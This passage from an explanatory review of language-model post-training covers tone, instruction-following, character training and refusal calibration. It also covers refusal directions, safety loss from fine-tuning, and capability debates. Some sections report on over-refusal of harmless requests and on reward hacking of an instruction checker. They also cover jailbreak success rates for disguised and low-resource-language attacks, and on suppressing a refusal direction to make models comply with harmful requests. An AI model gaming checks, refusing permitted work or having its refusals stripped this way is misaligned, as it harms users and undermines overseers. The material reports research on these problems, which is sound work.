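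Cheng and colleagues also looked for this in a real model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after. A language model sorted the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected from reweighting.

However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether training invented these strategies, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, so reweighting need not make the model use one strategy for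 every problem.

These studies concern reasoning, but it seems reasonable to infer that they extend to tone. If a reward checks only that an answer is brief and correct, a model that was sometimes formal and sometimes chatty could stay that way. Supervised fine-tuning would pull it towards the tone of its training examples, which are often written by another model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

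### What raw text teaches instead

Continued pretraining has no reward or preferred response. Its loss covers every token of a document and is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 90% of the answers in a forum archive ramble, a model that fits the archive perfectly will produce rambling answers 90% of the time when it continues a thread from that forum. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a developer wants the model to recognise but not to assert in half its answers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

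| Training | What the model trains on | What becomes more likely | What happens to a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Documents | Every token of the document | The model imitates it if it's in the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen responses | Every token of the response | The developer leaves it out |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses | The better response, relative to the worse | It becomes less likely |
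| Reinforcement learning | The model's own responses | Responses with above-average reward | It becomes less likely |

A developer could probably shift a model's tone through continued pretraining on documents full of direct answers, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on selected text. But less of the training would concern how to answer. If a 1,000-token page contains one 20-token answer, only 2% of the terms in the loss come from the answer, and the rest train the model to reproduce the question, the menus and the other posts. Continued pretraining is therefore an indirect way to change tone, and it gives the developer no way to mark one answer as worse than another.

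### InstructGPT

OpenAI put supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning together in 2022 to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
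2. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model with 6 billion weights.
3. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty and, in the final version, some pretraining text mixed in to limit forgetting. (Lambert's lecture gives a much higher figure for this step, about 100,000 prompts.)

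Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT met constraints in the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

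The study shows that a modest amount of post-training can matter more to users than a large increase in model size. It doesn't compare post-training with continued pretraining, because nobody put the same effort into training GPT-3 on more raw text. The judgements also came from a small group following OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues don't present them as the preferences of people in general.

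The effect of post-training depends heavily on what the training rewards. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to either model nearly four times out of five. The collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while more than half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing or brainstorming. Even in supervised fine-tuning, getting better at predicting tokens isn't the same as becoming a better assistant. During that stage of InstructGPT's training, the model's loss on unseen examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, but OpenAI made 16 passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept rising.

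### Instruction-following in recent models

Developers can now replace the human judge with a program when an instruction is easy to check. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gave a response a reward of 1 if it met every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. They published the scores that both 7-billion-parameter versions got after each training stage. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version doesn't.

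| Model and test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Think, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Instruct, IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Instruct, IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, as you would expect from the only stage that directly rewarded obeying constraints. Some of the IFEval gain probably reflects practice, since the training prompts used the same types of constraint as the test. IFBench is better evidence because it tests types that the model hasn't practised, and there the Instruct model gained only 3 points. Extending the 32-billion-weight Think model's run from 750 steps to 2,300 raised its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score was still climbing.

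A model can also learn to pass the checker with responses that are worse for the reader. When Ettinger and colleagues gave rewards only for meeting IFEval-style constraints, higher IFEval scores came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the quality of chat responses. Mixing in other tasks, including chat responses scored by a language model, largely prevented this.

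Other developers report larger gains. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compares Evon's final supervised checkpoint with one taken at step 40 of reinforcement learning. IFBench rose from 21.7 to 44.3, and the share of individual IFEval instructions that the model followed rose from 73.3% to 87.2%. But on a Hindi version of IFEval, that share slipped from 60.5% to 59.6%, so the improvement in English didn't carry over to Hindi, even though the model was built for Indian languages.

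*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an instruction-following stage that raised the model's IFBench score by 14 points to 77.8, and its score on a multi-turn conversation test by 24.7 points to 55.8. The stage worked better after the model had trained on reasoning, presumably because a model that can think through several constraints produces more good responses for training to reward.

### Length and character

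Preference training tends to make models ramble. Human and automatic judges have often rated longer answers as more helpful, so the preferred response in a pair is usually the longer one, and the model learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, a fifth of the preferred responses were more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected ones. For chat, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model gave shorter, more direct answers. It scored lower on some mathematics tests at that stage, but the team's own testers almost always preferred it, and it ended up stronger after reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* also reports that answers became shorter during training, but for a different reason. Its rubrics covered only what a response had to contain, so padding didn't raise the score and could break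 a constraint.

Developers can target a tone more deliberately. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 personalities, including sarcastic, poetic and loving. For each personality, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease gently. A larger model then answered a set of prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts in its usual manner. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train the small model to prefer the in-character answers. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 12,000 descriptions of itself and conversations with itself that it had generated.

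To measure the change, the researchers asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, then had another model guess which it had chosen. Repeating this 25,000 times produced each model's ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving personality, so models with different habits had come to behave much alike.

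The new tone was also hard to remove. When users told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, those given a personality by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. OpenAI reached a similar view after the GPT-4o update. Its GPT-5 system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, describes system prompts as easier to modify than post-training but more limited in effect. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training.

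Maiya and colleagues used other models as judges, and their largest model had about 8 billion weights, so the result may not transfer to much larger assistants. Training a personality can also sometimes change the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. The sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of one model all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own voice. But models trained to have a "misaligned" personality, defined by statements that called for plausible advice that would mislead people, gave more wrong answers on tests of factual knowledge.

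## How are refusals adjusted?

A model can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, as some models did when asked how to kill a Linux process. Developers who reduce one of these errors often increase the other.

To see why, suppose a model in effect gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them.

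| Model and threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, lenient | 309 | 67 |
| Original model, middle | 159 | 159 |
| Original model, strict | 67 | 309 |
| Better model, middle | 67 | 67 |

(The counts assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The averages of the two groups are 2 standard deviations apart for the original model and 3 for the better one.)

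Only the threshold changes in the first three rows. Moving it from lenient to strict prevents 242 harmful answers but causes 242 needless refusals. In the last row, the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than it did at the same middle threshold.

The best threshold depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. If they are equally bad, the middle of the original model's three thresholds is best, with 318 errors. If a harmful answer is five times as bad, the strict threshold is better, with a weighted error total of 644 against 954 for the middle one. A developer might therefore be much stricter about biological weapons than about insults.

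A real language model has no dial like this. Its threshold is implicit in the weights and can differ from topic to topic. Developers test the model to find out where training has put the threshold.

### Policies, examples and rewards

Developers start from a written policy. OpenAI intended an earlier version of its Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse. More detailed policies deal with particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour used to base refusals on the request, so the model refused if someone asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or for something too close to that.

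Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from this approach. They asked o3, one of the company's reasoning models, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small firework charge. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious. A model trained this way can fail when a user hides a harmful purpose behind innocent wording.

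The newer approach, safe completions, is based on the safety of the response. Under the revised policy, a response is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not usable instructions. If the user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model refuses to give even general information.

The model can now answer fully, give general guidance without the operational details, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. OpenAI teaches it to choose between these responses with supervised fine-tuning, using examples that other models help to write. A reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards any unsafe answers. The model in training learns from the remaining reasoning and answers.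 OpenAI leaves the policy out of its prompts, so it has to apply the policy from memory.

Reinforcement learning refines this behaviour. Each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. With invented scores, the firework question might work out like this:

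| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General guidance and where to find the official standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, a clearly unsafe response scores zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI averaged them instead, a response giving the full specifications would score almost as high as a bare refusal.

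*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the model of the same name, describes a check of responses that had broken the company's safety policy. The reward model trained on human preferences still gave 87.8% of them at least 3 out of 5. The developers therefore give any response that breaks the policy the minimum reward, without grading its quality. Another judge compares how fully each response engages with the request against how fully it should, so needless refusals also lose reward.

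The training prompts also have to include cases where the model might wrongly comply and cases where it might wrongly refuse. Microsoft AI collects harmful prompts from people and programs that try to make the model misbehave. It adds borderline prompts, which touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer, and labels them "do-not-refuse". Without these, a model could get high rewards by refusing everything that looked suspicious.

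### What safe completions changed

OpenAI tested safe completions by comparing two pairs of models. The first pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training, and differed only in whether OpenAI had used refusal training or safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to another 2,000 prompts, mostly to see how the models handled illicit behaviour.

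| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: response is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: response is the more helpful one | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: response is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: response is the more helpful one | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safety as scored by the automatic grader improved mainly on dual-use questions, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It stayed about the same on openly malicious prompts, but fell slightly on those about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, though some of that advantage may come from GPT-5 Thinking being more capable.

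The remaining mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This fits the design of the reward, which penalises severe violations more than slight ones.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A model can gain a point or two just by refusing more informatively, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition, safety advice scores 2 and a suitable alternative can score 3. The average excludes unsafe responses, so the increase is not evidence that the model complied with more harmful requests.

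The controlled pair is also good evidence on the choice between post-training and continued pretraining, because the two models had the same pretraining data and changing one part of post-training was enough to change how they refused. As with InstructGPT, though, OpenAI didn't try to get the same effect by training on raw text. OpenAI also built and graded both models, but this is less of a concern because the human reviewers used their own standards.

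### Testing for both errors

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful prompts. Developers therefore also use over-refusal tests, which consist of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest and OR-Bench are two public examples.

Microsoft also pairs two measures, the share of highly sensitive prompts on which the response passes a safety judge and the share of low-risk prompts that the model answers without refusing, hedging or needlessly holding something back. The developers gave extra weight to prompts that the model gets right only some of the time, because further training is most likely to help with those.

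Every release candidate must reach a minimum score on a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the last accepted release. Microsoft tests policy areas separately as well as together, so that a better average can't mask a decline in one area, such as self-harm. To choose the minimum, its developers plot the best combinations of safety, over-refusal and general quality achieved in that release cycle. They look for the point where a little more safety begins to worsen the other two disproportionately, and set the minimum at a fixed percentile along the curve.

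This is the trade-off in the first table, measured on real models. The minimum is relative to other versions from the same cycle, so a version that passes could still give more harmful answers than the public would accept.

Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories of harm. MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five, with the largest leads on self-harm, elections and politics, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models scored 88 on AIR-Bench, a public safety test. The internal comparison probably favours Microsoft somewhat, because its judges applied Microsoft's policy and Anthropic had trained Sonnet to follow a different one.

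Plainly worded requests are the easiest to judge. When testers disguised harmful requests, the share that got through ranged from 4.4% for the simplest disguises to 26.8% for attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Outside testers found that the model sometimes complied with requests in less widely used languages when it reliably refused the same requests in English. Microsoft added safety examples in those languages and closed a significant part of the gap. Post-training suits this kind of repair because developers can turn the failures testers find into new training prompts.

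### When the policy changes

Sometimes the model follows the policy well enough and the developer changes the policy itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

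OpenAI's revised Model Spec may change fewer refusals than its new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged and that the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same. He did notice that the highest-level rules put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

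Publishing a new policy doesn't change a model's weights. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and said it was testing new training methods. To train a revised rule into a model, a developer would typically relabel the affected prompts, produce new example responses, give the judges the new rule, and then train and test again. Language-model judges speed this up. Microsoft AI values them because developers can adapt their feedback quickly, without waiting for new human ratings and a retrained reward model.

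Continued pretraining on the text of the new policy might teach the model what the policy contains, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model follow it.

### What controls refusal inside a model

Developers can change refusals without changing most of a model's abilities. One likely reason is that refusal depends on a fairly simple internal signal. For each token it processes, a model computes thousands of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

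*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that one direction in each model's activations largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with many harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Their other abilities changed little.

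Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent directions that affect refusal (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025). Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). These two correspond roughly to the two ways of changing the counts in the first table. Better judgement of harm reduces both errors, while a stronger or weaker tendency to refuse only moves the threshold.

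Other researchers have used directions to adjust how a model refuses. SafeSteer, a 2025 method by Ghosh and colleagues, uses a different direction for each category of harm to move the model towards safe content. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related method that keeps the refusal but makes it more explanatory and constructive. Both methods work while the model is running, without further training.

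Such experiments don't rule out side effects from training on refusals, because training can change any of the weights. Microsoft's experience suggests that refusals can be adjusted mostly, but not entirely, separately from other abilities. In the fine-tuning stage that combined its three specialist models into one, general helpfulness and safety data made up a third of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, which was enough in practice. A short stage of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced over-refusal. During that stage, the model's reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse unless the developers kept some science and coding problems in the training data.

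### How harmless training weakens refusals

A behaviour that depends on a few internal signals may also be easy to damage by accident. An update meant to teach something else can disturb those signals, and the training loss won't measure the damage unless the training data include requests that the model should refuse.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how large this effect can be and tested ways to prevent it. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked similar. They then fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks, with no harmful data, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, averaged over three tests.

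| Task | Harmful compliance, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, with replay | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Python programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7 | 18.9 |

The damage varied widely between tasks. After learning to solve school mathematics problems, the model complied with about two thirds of harmful requests, but after learning to classify film reviews it complied with only 6.2%.

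The remedy in the table is a form of replay called dark experience replay. The developer keeps a small set of safety examples, equal to 5% of the new task's data, which came to 250 for the mathematics task. For each one, the software also stores the raw scores that the model gave to possible next tokens before fine-tuning. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

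Here $z$ stands for the stored scores, $f_\theta(x)$ for the current model's scores on the same prompt, and $\lambda$ for the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on the safety examples and leaves it freer to change elsewhere. It lowered scores on the new tasks by 1 to 3 points.

Replay can also make a model refuse too much. In harder runs, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model complied with 76.7% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics data, and refused 1.3% of harmless requests that resembled them. With replay, it complied with 2.3% and refused 14.4%. Part of the protection therefore seems to have come from the model refusing more readily overall.

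Another method, learning without forgetting, gave a better balance in the same test, with 2.7% harmful compliance and 3.0% over-refusal. It keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to their earlier values and uses no stored safety examples. But when the researchers raised the harmful share of the data to a fifth, harmful compliance rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% under replay.

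These were small, old models, and the researchers had taught them to refuse with only 10,000 examples. Commercial models get much more safety training, so the 66% figure is a poor guide to how much they would lose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. It fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, and found a smaller but still clear effect.

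| Training examples | Harmful compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful compliance, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Those with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Those with moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

An example has a large gradient when the model's usual response is very different from the one in the training data. Many of the examples with large gradients were short-answer tasks, where the training response was only a few words long and the model would normally have written much more. Training on harmless content could therefore still change the model in harmful ways.

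Training on the large-gradient examples also left the models' outputs closer to the pretrained model's and further from the post-trained model's, as measured by KL divergence. Bach and colleagues interpret this as a partial return to the model's state before it learned to refuse, though they call their evidence on the mechanism preliminary.

Choosing examples with moderate gradients limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals better, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. Selecting examples this way is attractive mainly because it needs no safety data, which helps a customer who fine-tunes someone else's model. A developer updating its own model has its original safety examples and can replay them. Harmless training can also weaken refusals, so it makes sense to replay these examples and repeat the tests for both kinds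 of error even when the update is only meant to change the model's tone.

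## Does post-training leave a model's abilities intact?

Post-training is an attractive way to change a model's tone or refusals only if it leaves the model's abilities intact. The usual view is that it does, because a model gets its knowledge and skills from pretraining, and post-training only selects how it responds. Whether this is right depends on what post-training adds to a model and what it removes.

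### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known form of this explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023). The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The main evidence was that fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 examples made it good at following instructions. A thousand examples can hold only a tiny part of what an assistant knows, so the model must have learned the rest earlier.

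In 2024, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no training. Other researchers have adapted models to new tasks by training small add-ons with less than 1% as many weights as the model.

Critics replied that a few examples rarely get the most out of a model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores on many tasks kept rising as they added fine-tuning data, and Lambert has made a similar objection. If a model lacked only the right format, its scores should level off quickly. Olmo 3's IFBench score did not level off quickly during a long reinforcement learning run.

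The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The hypothesis doesn't define what score a model needs to count as having a capability, or how much training still counts as teaching a format.

### How much has to be added to a pretrained model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the dispute into a measurement. Suppose a friend already has a copy of a model, and you want to send the smallest possible file that will bring it up to a given score on some task. The size of that file is the task's complexity, given the model:

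$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P$ a program that can use those weights. The program's length includes its code and any prompt, training examples or new weights it contains, but not standard software libraries. The hypothesis is that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough to reach the target score once you have a pretrained model.

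Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short ones and reported the best they found. Some programs put a few examples in the prompt, others fine-tuned the model on a small compressed dataset, and the longest ones contained new weights.

Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is about as much data as a short paragraph, and well over half of it was code, so the few examples that fit in the rest can't have taught the model arithmetic. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation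 matches a reference, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Getting their best score from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B took about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes for IFEval. With the post-trained version, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training had therefore reduced the information needed for good performance by a factor of hundreds or thousands. That performance still depended on pretraining. A copy of the network with random weights never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, whereas the pretrained one reached 67.6%.

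The results for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, fit the hypothesis less well. Before post-training, its GSM8K score levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. The score was then 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after post-training. On IFEval, the best score was 49.6% before post-training and 70.5% after. Either post-training added a good deal, or there are better programs that the researchers didn't find.

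The comparison probably makes post-training look more powerful than it is, for two reasons. First, the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Second, the pretrained checkpoints in most of the experiments came from the end of the first training stage. If that was true here too, the "after" models had also been through mid-training, which for SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens.

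These experiments support the hypothesis about where most of the information comes from, at least for the tasks tested. They also show why the critics were partly right, since gaining the last few points of a score can take far more data than gaining the first fifty.

### Whether a model uses what it represents

Post-training can also change how well a model uses information it already has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this in six open base models and their post-trained versions by comparing each model's answers with its internal activations. Laubrock read the activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true.

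The comparison uses d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of two groups. In the invented example about refusals, the original model's d′ was 2 and the better model's was 3. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the groups apart, and a negative value means it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

One test used negated statements, such as a statement that a city is not in a certain country. The probes reached the test's maximum d′ of 4.54 in every base model. The table shows the d′ of the answers from four of the models.

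| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not available | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The base version of Apertus contained enough information to classify every statement correctly, but its answers tended to be wrong. A further probe suggested that its general signal for truth reflected whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". Supervised fine-tuning fixed the answers completely. The base version of OLMo 3 did not have this problem, and post-training made its answers slightly worse.

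In another test, the models had to say whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. The effect of post-training varied a lot with the model and the wording of the question.

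Laubrock suggests that the examples used in post-training explain the contrast. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none to judge whether a text was by an AI. To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 with 2,000 correctly labelled news texts added to the data. The model's d′ rose to 4.28 on other news texts and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on chat messages, because the signs of AI writing in news are misleading in chats. The probes found about as much information about authorship in the model as they had before this fine-tuning.

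This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. Most of the information was there before post-training, but post-training determined whether the model's judgements were any good, as well as choosing a format. It also changed some of the early and middle layers, and in OLMo 2 it changed how the model represented a negated statement. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests because the texts are private.

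### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

Reinforcement learning produces large gains in mathematics and programming, which seems to conflict with the idea that post-training only brings out abilities the model already has. Researchers disagree about whether these gains come from new abilities or from more reliable use of existing ones.

Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

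$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can do. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts. We would expect this if the training mostly changes the probabilities of solutions that the base model already produces.

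Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places in a model's output where reinforcement learning helps. They used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised the model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side, using the trained model's next token wherever the two ranked different tokens highest and letting the base model generate the rest.

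| What wrote the solution | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, beginning with "Alright" and using its own top choice wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

In the fourth row, the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain. The word "Alright" alone, which usually began the trained model's answers, recovered about a third of the gain. The base model could evidently produce most of a correct solution but often went wrong at a few important points.

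Those few choices weren't simply the base model's own preferences made stronger. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that favours whole solutions the base model finds likely, and it did not consistently improve results on these problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable but less varied, and it missed some solutions because of the lost variety.

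In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit can be moved. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, so it hardly affected the range of problems the models could solve. One reason is that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, as with the eight rambling answers about rice.

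Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned on those before running reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and training could have made such rare successes more frequent.

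On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, while training on a better model's solutions can add new abilities. Both studies used mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion weights, so the much longer training runs at leading developers may have different effects. The dispute matters less for changes of tone, which need no new ability.

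### The alignment tax

Post-training can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax because it comes from training the model to behave better. To reduce it, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's later training.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reviews early reports that models lose some abilities in post-training. DeepSeek found that instruction tuning made even a model with 67 billion weights worse at completing sentences. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models repeatedly and found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 10%, and that the larger ones forgot more. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Yong Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of abilities, or "alignment tax", after reinforcement learning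 from human feedback. Of the remedies tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after the training worked best.

Many of these experiments trained a model on one narrow task after another, which isn't how developers usually make an assistant. Harmon and colleagues instead examined nearly 30 pairs of models, most of them publicly released, and compared each trained model with the checkpoint it started from.

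### Counting the answers lost and gained

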